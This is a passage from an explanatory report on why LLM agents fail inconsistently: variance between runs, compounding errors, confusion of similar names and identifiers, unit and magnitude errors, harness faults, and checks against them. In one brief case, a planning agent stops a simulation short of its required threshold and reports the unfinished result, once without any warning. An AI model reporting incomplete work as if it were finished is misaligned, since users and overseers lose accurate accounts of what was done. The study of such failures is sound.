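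The objection is still partly right, because pass^5 must approach 1 as pass@1 does. The evidence for a plateau is also limited. It comes from two benchmarks with one harness each, and newer models have since replaced those in the study. On Terminal-Bench, Sediqin and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 still varied between runs, but less than their predecessors, although the decrease was small enough to be chance.

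### Which parts of a run vary?

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compares agents' tool calls across repeated runs to find where the runs diverge, which a success rate doesn't show. Six models each did 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact's address and sending an email, ten times at a temperature of 1, for 1,140 traces in total. The ten tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same request, so the differences had to start with the model. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest are GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

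Yagubyan scored the similarity of each pair of runs in two ways, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The first score is based on how many insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn one run's sequence of tool names into the other's. The second goes through the calls in order and measures the share of argument values that the two runs have in common. Tool order averaged 0.87 and arguments averaged 0.69, so the agents mostly called the same tools in the same order but gave them somewhat different arguments.

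Agents' behaviour varied most on tasks with unclear instructions, such as "Get me ready for the investor call". Tool-call arguments scored 0.52 on these tasks and 0.72 on the clearer ones, a gap larger than the typical difference between models. Agents' closing messages almost never matched word for word, even when the tool calls did, so an automated test that compares the final text would fail nearly every time.

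Of the pairs of runs that diverged, 60% did so within the first two steps. Yagubyan concludes that a monitor could compare just the first two tool calls with those of a reference run. But even the hard tasks averaged only three calls, so runs had few later steps at which to diverge. The result may not hold for an agent that makes a hundred calls. The check would also miss the payment to Anderson Freight, which went wrong only at the third call.

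Surprisingly, variation in the arguments did not predict failure. The correlation between argument consistency and success was only 0.12 and could easily have been chance. By contrast, task and model combinations with a stable tool order succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the rest. Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign. This is plausible for most of it, since an agent that searches for "alice" instead of "Alice", or rewords the body of an email, still completes the task.

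But you can't tell from the average whether an argument is safe to vary, because the score gives every argument the same weight. Suppose the invoice agent pays supplier S-104 instead of S-117 in one of ten runs. Its tool order scores 1 because it is identical in every run, and its arguments score 0.97 because only one supplier number differs. Now suppose the payment call also has a memo field, and another agent always pays the right supplier but words the memo differently each time. Its arguments score 0.88, so it is rated less consistent than the agent that sent 48,200 euros to the wrong supplier.

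There are two other reasons to be cautious about the correlation. The study marked success by matching patterns in the tool calls and final text, without human judges, and on one of the unclear tasks any call to the calendar tool counted as success. It also compared arguments step by step, so an extra call early in a run makes the arguments of every later call look different. A firm that uses an agent for payments would do better to check the supplier number and the amount separately, and ignore the wording of the memo.

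### Variation in tasks that need more inference

In the office tasks, most arguments were in the request or could be found with one lookup, but an agent may also have to infer a setting that nobody has stated. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write scripts for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. They gave the same instructions 100 times for each of three simulations and checked every script against a list of requirements.

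With only a search tool for the program's manual, the agent wrote a correct script in 42% of attempts to calculate how well a material conducts heat. Its most common mistake was leaving out one option that the calculation needs. It never succeeded at a harder task, which involved depositing copper atoms on a surface and required combining rules from two pages of the manual. All these scripts had correct syntax, so a simple error check would have accepted them.

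Park and colleagues conclude that runs vary little when instructions are explicit and much more when the agent has to infer technical details. Their results only partly fit this. On the remaining task, which tracks the movement of lithium ions, just 1% of scripts were correct, and every incorrect script misused the same option, so the error was consistent. As a task demands more inference, an agent that used to succeed every time may begin to fail occasionally, then about half the time, when its results vary most, and eventually almost always.

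The researchers then ran the whole simulation 30 times with Paimon, a system in which one agent plans the work, others carry it out, and a group of models reviews each part. The user receives a single number, the rate at which lithium ions move through a battery liquid. Of the 30 runs, 22 had no errors, four had minor errors that did not spoil the result, and four were silent failures. No run crashed or returned an obviously absurd number. A simpler version with one agent failed silently in 12 of 30 runs. With so few runs, Paimon's true rate of silent failure could be anywhere from about 5% to 30%.

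The written procedure required the planning agent to extend the simulation if a measure of fit fell below 0.97. In seven of these runs, the value was slightly too low. The agent extended the simulation in three of them, reported the unfinished result with a warning in another three, and reported it without a warning in one. When it stopped early, it cited the user's request for a "quick" simulation. Its instructions didn't cover how to report a result that missed the threshold, so its reporting varied between runs.

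### Do small errors add up over a long task?

If an agent has a 0.99 probability of getting each step right, and a task has 100 steps that must all be right, the chance of success is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37. An agent can therefore do very well on individual steps and still fail most long tasks. The same arithmetic applies to pass^k, with repeated attempts in place of steps.

Park and colleagues observed this kind of decline when they divided the lithium simulation into five stages and stopped each run at its first failure. In the simplest version of their system, 30% of 300 runs passed all five stages, which corresponds to an average pass rate of 78% per stage. They therefore warn that reliability on a short workflow doesn't transfer to a longer one.

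Their test ended a run at its first failed stage, but agents in ordinary use can often recover. If a tool returns an error message, the agent can read it and try again. Paimon's reviewing models flagged the missing option in the heat calculation and sent the script back to the agent, which corrected it. If an agent repairs half of its mistakes before they do any damage, the chance of success over 100 steps rises from 0.37 to 0.61. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance is 0.90. But an agent is much more likely to repair a mistake that causes a crash than one that passes a plausible but wrong number to the next step.

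The calculation also assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If one invoice in a hundred has a layout that makes the model misread everything on it, and the agent handles all the others perfectly, each step is still right 99% of the time on average. But now 99% of the runs succeed, because the errors all fall in the same few runs. The failures in the lithium scripts had a shared cause of this kind. In Sediqin and colleagues' tests with Sonnet 4.6, the agent passed 12 tasks every time and never passed 63 others. These results also fit shared causes better than steady, independent errors, which would have made most long tasks at least somewhat unreliable.

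So 0.37 is only a rough guide, and an engineer can't work out an agent's reliability on long tasks by testing its steps separately. The agent's chance of getting a step right depends on everything that has happened so far in that run, including any mistake already in the context. The invoice agent almost always marked the invoice as paid, and it did so even in the run where the money had gone to the wrong company.

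## Why do models mix up similar names and identifiers?

An agent that works with records has to get short strings, such as customer names and order numbers, exactly right. It can confuse two similar names. For example, a shop's agent helping a customer called Maria Keller might attribute to her a fact about another customer, Marta Keller. It can also change a character while copying an identifier, or copy the identifier correctly but put it in the wrong place.

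| Error | Example | Why the tool accepts the call |
|---|---|---|
| Fact attached to the wrong name | Maria asks for a refund, and the agent refunds Marta's order | The order exists and qualifies for a refund |
| Identifier changed in copying | The agent refunds order 88230 instead of 88203 | Another customer's order has the number 88230 |
| Valid identifier in the wrong place | The agent sends a parcel to A-12, Maria's billing address, instead of A-31, her delivery address | Both addresses are on her account |

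All three calls succeed because the shop's tools, like the invoice agent's payment tool, check that a value is valid but not that it is the right one.

A copying error is the most likely to cause an error message, because the altered string may match nothing. The chance of a match depends on the share of possible identifiers in use. If the shop has issued 90,000 of the 100,000 five-digit order numbers, a random wrong number belongs to a real order 90% of the time. A UUID, a common type of identifier with 32 hexadecimal digits, has so many possible values that an altered one almost never matches a record.

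### How a model links a name to its facts

To answer a question about Maria, a model has to work out which facts in its context belong to her, a task researchers call entity binding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that in longer lists, models find the answer only partly by its position. Earlier studies, mostly of very short lists, had suggested that models rely on position.

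Suppose the context reads "Ann ordered ale, Joe ordered jam, Pete ordered pie, and Tim ordered tea", and the question is what Tim ordered. With the positional mechanism, the model identifies that Tim is in the fourth clause and retrieves the item from the fourth clause. With the lexical mechanism, it retrieves the item from whichever clause contains the name "Tim". With the reflexive mechanism, it follows a pointer directly to "tea".

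The model needs the reflexive mechanism when the question is reversed to "Who ordered tea?" A model processes text from left to right, so its internal values for "tea" can include information about Tim, but its values for "Tim" can't include anything about tea. A lexical search for the name that goes with "tea" therefore finds nothing stored at "Tim", and the model has to get a pointer to "Tim" and follow it.

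All three mechanisms normally lead to the same answer, so the answer doesn't reveal which one the model used. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used interchange interventions, which copy internal values from a model's run on one text into its run on another. This is their example, with "ordered" in place of "loves":

| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Ann ordered ale | Joe ordered ale |
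| Clause 2 | Joe ordered jam | Ann ordered pie |
| Clause 3 | Pete ordered pie | Pete ordered jam |
| Clause 4 | Tim ordered tea | Tim ordered tea |
| Question | What did Tim order? | What did Ann order? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

The researchers took the values at the end of the second question, just before the model retrieves its answer, and inserted them into the run on the first text. If the values encode "second clause", the model outputs "jam". If they encode "Ann", it outputs "ale", which is what Ann ordered in the first text. If they encode a pointer to "pie", it outputs "pie".

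An answer of "pie" could also mean that the researchers had copied a finished answer. To check, they changed Ann's item in the second text to "cod", which doesn't appear in the first text. If the copied values already contained the answer, the first run would have answered "cod", but it didn't. It did answer "cod" when they copied the values from one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer.

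In lists of 20 groups, position alone largely determined the answer when it pointed to the start or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in Gemma 2 2B, the small Google model that the researchers examined most closely. In the middle of the list, the positional signal was spread over several neighbouring groups, and the model relied more on the other two mechanisms.

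The researchers then wrote a formula for the score that each group *i* receives:

*Yᵢ* = *w*ₚ · N(*i*; *P*, *σ*²) + *w*ₗ · [*i* = *L*] + *w*ᵣ · [*i* = *R*]

*P*, *L* and *R* are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, and the *w* terms are weights fitted to the data. N is a bell curve centred on *P*, whose width *σ* is greatest around the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to the model's actual probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every group as equally likely.

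The formula suggests how similar names could cause mix-ups. In an invented example that ignores the reflexive term, a model is asked about customer 10 in a list of twenty. The bell curve adds 2.0 to customer 10 and 1.8 to customer 11, and the lexical term adds 4.0 to customer 10 alone. The scores are 6.0 and 1.8, so the softmax function makes customer 10 about 67 times as likely as customer 11. If the two customers have almost the same name, the lexical term might instead add 2.1 to customer 10 and 1.9 to customer 11. The scores would then be 4.1 and 3.7, and customer 10 would be only about 1.5 times as likely as customer 11.

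The split between similar names is a conjecture. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used distinct names in every list, so they didn't measure what happens when two look alike. They also deliberately made the three mechanisms disagree, so the 20% figure isn't an error rate. In ordinary text the mechanisms agree, and one weak signal may do no harm. The nine models they tested came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, had 2 to 72 billion parameters, and date from 2024.

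Applying these results to mix-ups in deployed agents is therefore an inference. It can be tested, because it predicts that wrong answers should come mostly from neighbouring records, and more often from the middle of long lists. A search for a name tends to return near matches next to each other, which would make mix-ups more likely. But a fading positional signal is a poor explanation for the invoice agent's mistake, because that agent had only two supplier records to choose from.

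An agent's context also tends to contain a lot of other text between the records. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism in Gemma 2 2B weakened. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

### Two people merged into one

In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by Ashley MacIsaac, a well-known Canadian fiddler, after local people saw false claims about him in a Google AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results. The overview listed convictions for sexual assault and other violent crimes. According to The Daily Beast's *Fiddler Sues Google After A.I. Wrongly Calls Him a Sex Offender*, it also listed him as being on Canada's sex offender registry for life.

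The accusations came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname, according to *AI Overview lo segnala come molestatore*, a Fanpage.it report that cites the Guardian. The First Nation apologised to MacIsaac, who is suing Google for 1.5 million Canadian dollars. A reader who searched for MacIsaac's name would have seen an ordinary summary, with no sign that it combined two people.

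In September 2026 the Regional Court of Aachen in Germany ordered Google to stop spreading answers that linked a doctor, a former university professor, to criminal proceedings. The proceedings were real, but the court confirmed from its own records that they concerned a different man, also a former professor. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* reports that the court issued the order as an emergency measure without first hearing from Google, which can still challenge it.

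These cases show that the error occurs in widely used products, but not how often it happens or what causes it inside the model. A search system might retrieve articles about the wrong person before the model writes anything. The model would then have to detect that the articles describe someone else, which is a different task from finding Tim's order in a tidy list.

### Why long identifiers are hard to copy

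Copying errors have a different cause, which starts with how the tokenizer splits text into tokens. It usually keeps common words whole and breaks rarer strings into pieces. For example, it might keep "Anderson" as one token and split "Andersen" into "And" and "ersen". Other pairs of similar names may share every token except the last, so a single wrong token turns one name into the other.

Random identifiers need many tokens. In *Using UUIDs in prompts is bad*, Hale counted 24 tokens in one UUID with OpenAI's tokenizer, while a three-digit number takes one. Small error rates compound over tokens as they do over the steps of a long task. If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a model would copy one UUID correctly 97.6% of the time. It would copy a list of 100 UUIDs without a mistake only 9% of the time, compared with 90% for 100 three-digit numbers.

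A random string also contains few clues to what comes next. Grammar and meaning rule out most wrong words in a sentence, but a wrong digit in a random number looks as plausible as the right one. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) make this point about long decimals in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*. They asked 11 open models to copy such numbers into Python code. About 41% of runs were perfect with 100 numbers of 28 digits each, but none were with 300 or 500 numbers.

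That drop overstates how often models alter digits. More than half of the runs with 500 numbers produced none of the numbers, and others stopped partway through, possibly because they reached an output length limit. The strongest model, gpt-oss-120b, copied all 100 numbers correctly in every run.

Hale tested identifiers more directly for Boundary, which makes a toolkit for building LLM applications. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, received 200 items in 100 classes and had to list each class once, with its items and an item count. Hale ran each version twice and counted misspelled identifiers, missing identifiers and wrong totals.

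| Identifiers in the prompt | Errors in run 1 | Errors in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| UUIDs | 29 | 68 |
| Integers from the start | 7 | 5 |
| UUIDs replaced by integers before the call | 5 | 6 |

The difference is large, but the test had two runs per version and was done by a vendor, Boundary, that is considering adding the replacement method to its product. The totals also include counting mistakes, so they don't show how many UUIDs the model altered. With 100 items in 50 classes, all three versions produced only 2 to 4 errors. Hale reports that a larger model, Claude Opus 4, reached 100% accuracy with integers and 80% with UUIDs.

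More recent models copy random text much better. In *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 copied strings of 30 to 3,000 random letters almost flawlessly. The 100 decimals that gpt-oss-120b copied perfectly come to about 2,900 characters, so the two studies are consistent for strong models at that length. But Guo and colleagues made only 50 attempts at each length, and even 50 perfect copies would be compatible with an error rate of several percent, far too high for an agent that makes thousands of payments.

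The same models often failed when the strings contained long runs of one letter. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, found a similar weakness in GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They built strings of 1,000 tokens by repeating a block of 4 to 10 tokens and then randomly changing some of the tokens. The models copied less accurately when more of the repetition remained.

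Wen and colleagues suggest that models copy partly by position and partly by matching. In matching, the model searches the original text for the last few tokens it wrote and continues with whatever follows them there. This works well for a random string, where a short sequence rarely occurs twice, but in a repetitive one the model may continue from the wrong place. They found signs of both methods in the attention patterns of a small model they trained.

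Real identifiers are rarely one repeated letter, but those from the same system often start with the same long string of characters. Suppose an agent has both ORD-2026-10-000417 and ORD-2026-10-000471 in its context. If it copies by matching what it has just written against earlier text, the shared beginning fits both orders. Continuing from the wrong one would produce another customer's valid order number. Neither study tested this hypothesis.

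An agent may also receive an identifier incorrectly in the first place. *τ-Elicitation* (2026) tests voice agents that collect details from simulated callers. When the agents directed the conversation themselves, they got 64% of the easier items and 44% of the harder ones right. Extra scaffolding raised these figures to 87% and 71%.

The chance that an agent got the same item right in all three attempts was 60% for dates, 47% for phone numbers, 3.3% for invented names and 1.7% for medications. Phone numbers were much easier than invented names, even though their digits are close to random. This is probably because each digit is one of ten familiar words, while an unfamiliar name can have several plausible spellings. These figures cover the whole process of hearing, asking and recording, so they are weak evidence of how well a model copies text.

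The harness can also change an identifier. JavaScript normally stores numbers in floating-point form, so a JavaScript program that reads the identifier 9007199254740993 as a number turns it into 9007199254740992. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) finds that all ten harnesses it examines change some tool calls after the model has written them. An evaluator judging only from the recorded runs blamed the model for 95.1% of the failures in production, although the software between the model and the tool had caused more than half. An engineer should therefore rule out a harness fault before concluding that the model miscopied an identifier.

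### When the identifier is valid but in the wrong place

An agent can copy identifiers correctly and still put them in the wrong fields. If a transfer tool takes one account to pay from and another to pay into, an agent that swaps them sends the money in the wrong direction. Because both accounts exist, the tool would normally reject the call only if the account entered as the payer lacked the funds.

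*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports related errors in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. The study looked at what agents did after a block of code failed partway through, when some of its changes had already been made. Of the 30 harmful recoveries in the sample, two-thirds repeated an action that had already taken effect. The rest deleted a user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

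They then considered a safeguard that compares the content of each call with earlier calls to catch duplicates. It would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases, but in none of those where the agent made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product, because a new mistake doesn't duplicate an earlier call. In 30 recoveries, the safeguard would also have flagged actions that the task required.

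### Aliases, second lookups and second fields

A harness can replace long identifiers with short aliases. In Hale's method, the code numbers the distinct UUIDs in the data, uses those numbers in the prompt, and converts the numbers in the model's reply back into UUIDs. This removes most opportunities for the model to miscopy a character, because it never has to write a long random string.

The drawback is that a mistake in copying an alias can select the wrong record. An altered UUID would almost certainly cause a "not found" error, but if 100 customers have the aliases 1 to 100, writing 47 instead of 41 selects another customer. Aliases also don't stop the model from choosing Marta instead of Maria, because the code converts whichever number it receives.

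In an agent, the numbering has to stay the same for the whole run, since an earlier step in the history may refer to customer 41. It should also stay the same between runs. Hale's sample code numbers the UUIDs in the order a Python set returns them, and for text strings this order can change each time the program starts. Two runs on identical data could then have different contexts, which makes a failure harder to reproduce. Sorting the identifiers before numbering them avoids this.

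Another remedy is for the harness to look up the record again just before the agent acts. If the agent is about to refund order 88230, the harness can fetch that order and find that it belongs to someone other than Maria. The harness has to compare the order with the name in the original request. If the agent has already confused the two women and the harness uses the agent's name for the customer, "Marta Keller", the order will match and the check will miss the error.

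Checking a second field helps when names are too similar to rely on. The harness could use ordinary code to check that the customer's date of birth or postcode matches as well as the name. But the second field has to differ between the people in question. The region would not have separated MacIsaac from the other man in Atlantic Canada, and "former university professor" described both men in the Aachen case. A strict comparison also blocks some legitimate requests, such as one from a customer who has moved and given a new postcode.

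Neither check catches the parcel that goes to Maria's billing address, because the name, account and postcode on that record are all hers. The shop could give billing and delivery addresses different prefixes and have the tool reject the wrong type. But that wouldn't help if Maria had two delivery addresses and the agent picked the wrong one.

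## Why do models misread units and orders of magnitude?

A document can put a number and its unit in different places. On the Andersen Freight invoice, the total is at the bottom and "all amounts in EUR thousands" is at the top. An agent that combines them wrongly usually gets an answer that is wrong by a factor of 10, 1,000 or more. A shop's tools can reject an order number that doesn't exist, but almost any number is a valid amount of money. The invoice agent's payment tool would accept either 48.2 or 48,200, because both are under the spending limit.

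| What goes wrong | Example | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| The unit is far from the number | A table header reads "in thousands", but the agent pays 48.2 euros | 1,000 times too small |
| A conversion happens twice | The agent converts 48.2 to 48,200, and the payment code multiplies by 1,000 again | 1,000 times too large |
| A library uses a different unit by default | A function expects kilometres but receives astronomical units | About 150 million times too small |
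| A decimal point appears | 35 becomes 3.5 | 10 times too small |
| An exponent loses its formatting | 10⁹ becomes 109 | About 9 million times too small |
| The agent misreads a logarithmic chart axis | Each labelled mark is ten times the one before, and the agent is one mark off | 10 times too large or too small |

### One quantity in several forms

*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested whether the form of a quantity affects a model's answer. The study generated 3,600 short arithmetic problems and restated many of them with equal quantities. For example, 0.5 became 1/2, 0.25 became 25%, 12 became "twelve", 8,230 became 8.23 × 10³, and 2 metres became 200 centimetres. Each of these five changes had 1,000 restated problems. The models were Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters (the larger one at two levels of compression), GPT-OSS-20B, and Mistral Small 4, which has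 119 billion parameters but uses 6.5 billion of them for each token.

Each problem in the unit test gave its quantities in a smaller unit but required the answer in the original one. Mistral Small 4 scored 0.699, compared with 0.980 on the same problems in their original units. The other systems scored between 0.971 and 0.999. Of Mistral's 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100, and 99 by 1,000.

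In one problem, Mistral had to find the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. It correctly calculated 11 × 330 = 3630 centimetres, but answered 3630 metres instead of 36.3.

Nearly all of these errors came from two of the four kinds of problem in the unit test. Mistral got 98% right when it had to add volumes, but only 61% when it had to take a fraction of a container's capacity and 44% when it had to multiply a length, as with the boards. So it could convert units, and its overall score depends heavily on the mix of problems in the test.

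You would expect this pattern if the model copied the count of smaller units directly into its answer. But Atta-Duncan cautions that the outputs don't reveal the internal cause. For example, the experiment didn't vary how the models split numbers into tokens, so it can't show whether tokenization was responsible.

Mistral's replies to these problems were also short, with a median of 11 tokens, while the Qwen models typically wrote 168 to 205. Both ran with reasoning off. A model that works through the conversion before answering might do much better, so the 0.699 is weak evidence about agents that reason at length.

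Each problem ran once, at temperature zero and with no other requests on the server. When Atta-Duncan repeated ten prompts, one of Mistral's answers changed from 33.79 to 33.7925, a difference in rounding. So most of the power-of-ten errors would probably recur on the same machine, although ten prompts are too few to be sure. With sampling, some errors might appear in only some runs.

Even if every error recurred, an engineer could easily mistake the errors for random ones. Mistral correctly answered 133 of the 300 length problems, all of which came from the same template with different numbers.

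### When the answer parser is at fault

The five systems scored much lower on problems in scientific notation, from 0.005 for Mistral to 0.347. Most of these apparent errors came from the parser, the program that extracted the number from each reply. It accepted 1.494e4 but not 1.494 x 10^4, although both mean 14,940. The prompt specified only "a number" and didn't list the accepted formats, so the rejected format didn't violate any instruction.

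After Atta-Duncan converted the second format into the first and reran the same parser, the scores rose to between 0.886 and 0.996. Mistral now had the highest score. Only 2 of the 5,000 answers were off by a power of ten. Many of the remaining failures were Qwen replies cut off by the length limit.

In an agent, a mismatch like this would be a harness fault. If the model returned "4.82 x 10^4" and the payment code read only as far as the first space, the firm would pay 4.82 euros instead of 48,200, and anyone who looked only at the payment would blame the model. A strict format check wouldn't catch Mistral's error, because "3630 meters" is a well-formed answer.

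### Units that are far from their numbers

Company accounts often state the unit once for a whole table. A model comparing two companies may have to combine a table in thousands with one in millions, and a company can change its unit from one year to the next.

In *Fin-RATE*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models 7,500 questions about reports that 43 companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They sorted the wrong answers into thirteen types. One type, "Units and Scales", covers misused financial units, wrong currencies, and confusion between ratios and absolute values. Rounding errors, wrong time periods and wrong formulas have their own types.

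On questions that covered several companies or several years, models with extra financial training made fewer numerical errors, including unit errors, than general open models. But they answered only 1.3% of the company comparisons correctly, and many of their replies were empty or off topic. They may have made fewer unit errors because they attempted fewer calculations, rather than because they handle units better.

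The counts are also imprecise because three of the tested models served as judges and assigned the error types, and the researchers kept any type that at least one of them chose. Each model answered each question only once, at a sampling temperature of 0.7, so the study can't show whether a model misread "in thousands" by chance or would do so every time.

An agent may also never receive the unit. Systems that search long documents usually split them into chunks and give the model only a few. Jiang and colleagues split the filings by standard section, which should keep most tables together with their headers. A system that splits every few hundred words could separate a table's last rows from the header that states the unit, which would be a harness fault.

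### Units in code that an agent writes

Many agents calculate by writing and running programs. A unit error in such a program may cause a visible failure, but the symptom can point to the wrong cause.

*Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a problem from GTOC 12, a 2023 competition in spacecraft trajectory design. The agent had to write programs that planned a fleet's trips to mine asteroids, and the competition's validator checked the results. None of the agent's attempts passed. To find out why, the researchers let it debug 20 of its plans at length, and they read more than 600 iterations by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro is several generations old.

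The paper describes inconsistent units and coordinate systems as the most critical and pervasive source of error, though it doesn't give a count. The agent mixed kilometres with metres and days with seconds. It also failed to convert between the units in the problem statement and the default units of outside libraries, such as one that supplies planetary positions.

In one kind of failure, the agent passed a distance in astronomical units to a Lambert solver, a function that looks for a path between two points in space that takes a given time. The solver takes distances in kilometres. One astronomical unit is about 150 million kilometres, roughly the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so the solver would have placed the Earth 1 kilometre from the Sun's centre. The solver found no path, and the agent concluded that the launch window was too narrow and widened it, which couldn't fix the error.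 The agent rarely printed intermediate values, although a printed distance of 1 would have revealed the mistake.

Del Campo and colleagues didn't rerun the model from identical contexts, so nobody knows how often it would have chosen the wrong unit again. Even if the model wrote the faulty line of code by chance, the program will repeat the error every time it runs until someone changes that line. This makes the error much easier to debug than a misread invoice, provided the engineer keeps the program.

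### A square root taken twice or never

Physicists who search for dark matter often publish their results as a curve showing which interaction strengths an experiment has ruled out for each possible particle mass. Yuan and Ramanathan (2026), in *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository*, built a system that reads new papers, extracts these curves, and proposes additions to a public collection.

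The vertical axis of such a figure may show the interaction strength *g* (the "coupling"), its square *g*², or one of many related quantities, so the values have to be converted to a standard form for the collection. In an early version of the system, both the model and the code that ran after it could do conversions. When one paper plotted the square of a coupling, sometimes both took the square root and sometimes neither did.

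Suppose *g* is 10⁻⁸, so the figure shows 10⁻¹⁶:

- One square root gives 10⁻⁸, which is correct.
- No square root leaves 10⁻¹⁶, which is too small by eight powers of ten.
- Two square roots give 10⁻⁴, which is too large by four powers of ten.

Yuan and Ramanathan report errors of about eight powers of ten for both mistakes, although by this arithmetic, taking the root twice is off by only half as many powers of ten as not taking it. In both cases, the model read the figure correctly, and the error arose because the design didn't specify which component should convert it.

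A missing square root is also harder to repair than a missing "thousands". Multiplying by 1,000 corrects a table in which every amount is 1,000 times too small, but no single factor works when every value is the square of what it should be, because the size of the error depends on the value. The system can automatically correct some slips between units such as GeV and eV, but the researchers disabled this when the quantity on the axis was in doubt, because it might "correct" a valid squared axis.

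They fixed this by moving all conversions into ordinary code. The model must now return the values exactly as plotted and name the quantity, and the code applies a reviewed conversion once. This change alone reduced the error for the same paper to 0.04 orders of magnitude, or about 10%.

The model can still label its values incorrectly. It might take the square root itself but report the results as squared, and the code would then take a second root. A separate check therefore tests whether the values are plausible for the quantity the model named. If they are far too large to be squares, the code does not take the root. In another example, this check kept a curve's error to about 15% (0.06 orders of magnitude) instead of six orders of magnitude.

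A fixed table of conversions can't convert a quantity it doesn't contain. By default, Yuan and Ramanathan now use an agent that interprets each paper's definitions and writes its own conversion code. With Claude Fable 5, the agent got at least 90% of the compared values within a factor of two on 79% of the papers they could score, while the older fixed pipeline did so on 43%. For one paper about particle decay, the agent converted the plotted decay rate into a coupling, whereas the pipeline recorded the right equation but left the values unconverted. The agent and the pipeline differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having the agent do the conversions.

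### Do the same errors come back?

Yuan and Ramanathan also tested how repeatable their results were by giving the agent the same 100 papers twice. They could score 92 of them both times. The median change in a paper's error was 0.002 of a power of ten, or about half a percent. The error changed by at least 0.1 of a power of ten, a factor of about 1.26, for seven papers. In the two with the largest changes, the agent had made different choices about which physical scenario to report and how to rescale the values.

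The fixed pipeline was less stable. Between two runs, its results changed by less than 0.03 orders of magnitude for half the papers, but by as much as seven orders of magnitude for a few. These large changes happened when the pipeline took its numbers from a different source, such as a sentence in the text instead of a figure, which it did for about 12% of papers.

Reading the values introduced little variation, and most of the large changes came from a few earlier choices about what to read and how to convert it. An engineer who reran a single paper would probably get almost the same number, whether or not it was right. The researchers didn't report repeated runs of the paper with the squared coupling, so it isn't clear whether the double conversion was random or happened every time under certain conditions.

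### How serious is a wrong unit?

Tests can miss these errors if they measure how similar an output is to the correct one. For example, an invoice record with nine of its ten fields correct might score 90% even if the wrong field is an amount 1,000 times too large.

In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this for document parsers, programs that turn pages into text and tables for models to read. They first decided how many points out of 100 to deduct for each kind of error, then revised their scoring program until it followed those rules.

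| Severity | Required loss | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | At least 10 points | mg/L becomes g/L; 10⁹ becomes 109; a chart value is off by an order of magnitude |
| Major | At least 5 points | A percent or currency sign disappears from the text |
| Minor | 1 to 25 points | 312,480 in the text becomes 312480 |
| Harmless | None | A table has the same contents in a different markup format |

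The researchers tested the scoring program by inserting errors into correct outputs. In one test, they added a decimal point to a number in each of 45 tables, such as changing 35 to 3.5. At first, only 56% of the altered tables lost the required ten points, because the program treated a changed number in a label as a rewording. After the researchers changed that rule, 98% of the tables lost the required points.

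Doulcet and colleagues set the severity levels by their own judgment, and the errors they inserted don't show how often real parsers make such mistakes. They work for LlamaIndex, whose parser ranks first on the benchmark. Still, their example shows that a scoring program designed to catch serious errors can miss a misplaced decimal point.

### Checks on magnitude

A plausibility check works well for small couplings because their squares fall in a different range. It works less well for amounts of money because a wrong amount is more likely to fall within the valid range. A range check is certain to catch an error by a given factor only if the largest valid amount divided by the smallest is less than that factor.

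Suppose Andersen Freight's invoices are always between 5,000 and 100,000 euros. The maximum is 20 times the minimum, so any error by a factor of 100 or 1,000 produces an amount outside the range. An error by a factor of 10 might stay within the range, as when 60,000 becomes 6,000. If the firm used one range for all its suppliers, from 20 euros for stationery to 100,000 for freight, a payment of 48.2 euros would pass.

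Asking the model the same question in different units is less promising as a way to catch errors. Atta-Duncan gave models 120 problems in three equivalent forms. Across all the systems and settings, the answers disagreed in 122 of 1,200 cases, but only one of those disagreements exposed a wrong final answer. When the wording changed but the numbers and units stayed the same, there were only 15 disagreements. Almost all the final answers were right, so the test can't show how well the method would work where errors are common.

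A more useful check compares extracted values with an independent figure. Yuan and Ramanathan's pipeline rejects a curve if it typically differs by more than a factor of 100 from values stated in the paper's text, as long as at least two of those values can be compared. In one run over 329 papers, this check rejected 26 extractions, though Yuan and Ramanathan don't know how many of those were correct.

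The invoice firm could similarly compare each payment with the purchase order. The harness would have to take the order's amount and currency from the firm's own database, because if the agent reads both documents and ignores "thousands" in both, it will find that 48.2 matches 48.2.

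## Why does the wording of a request change the result?

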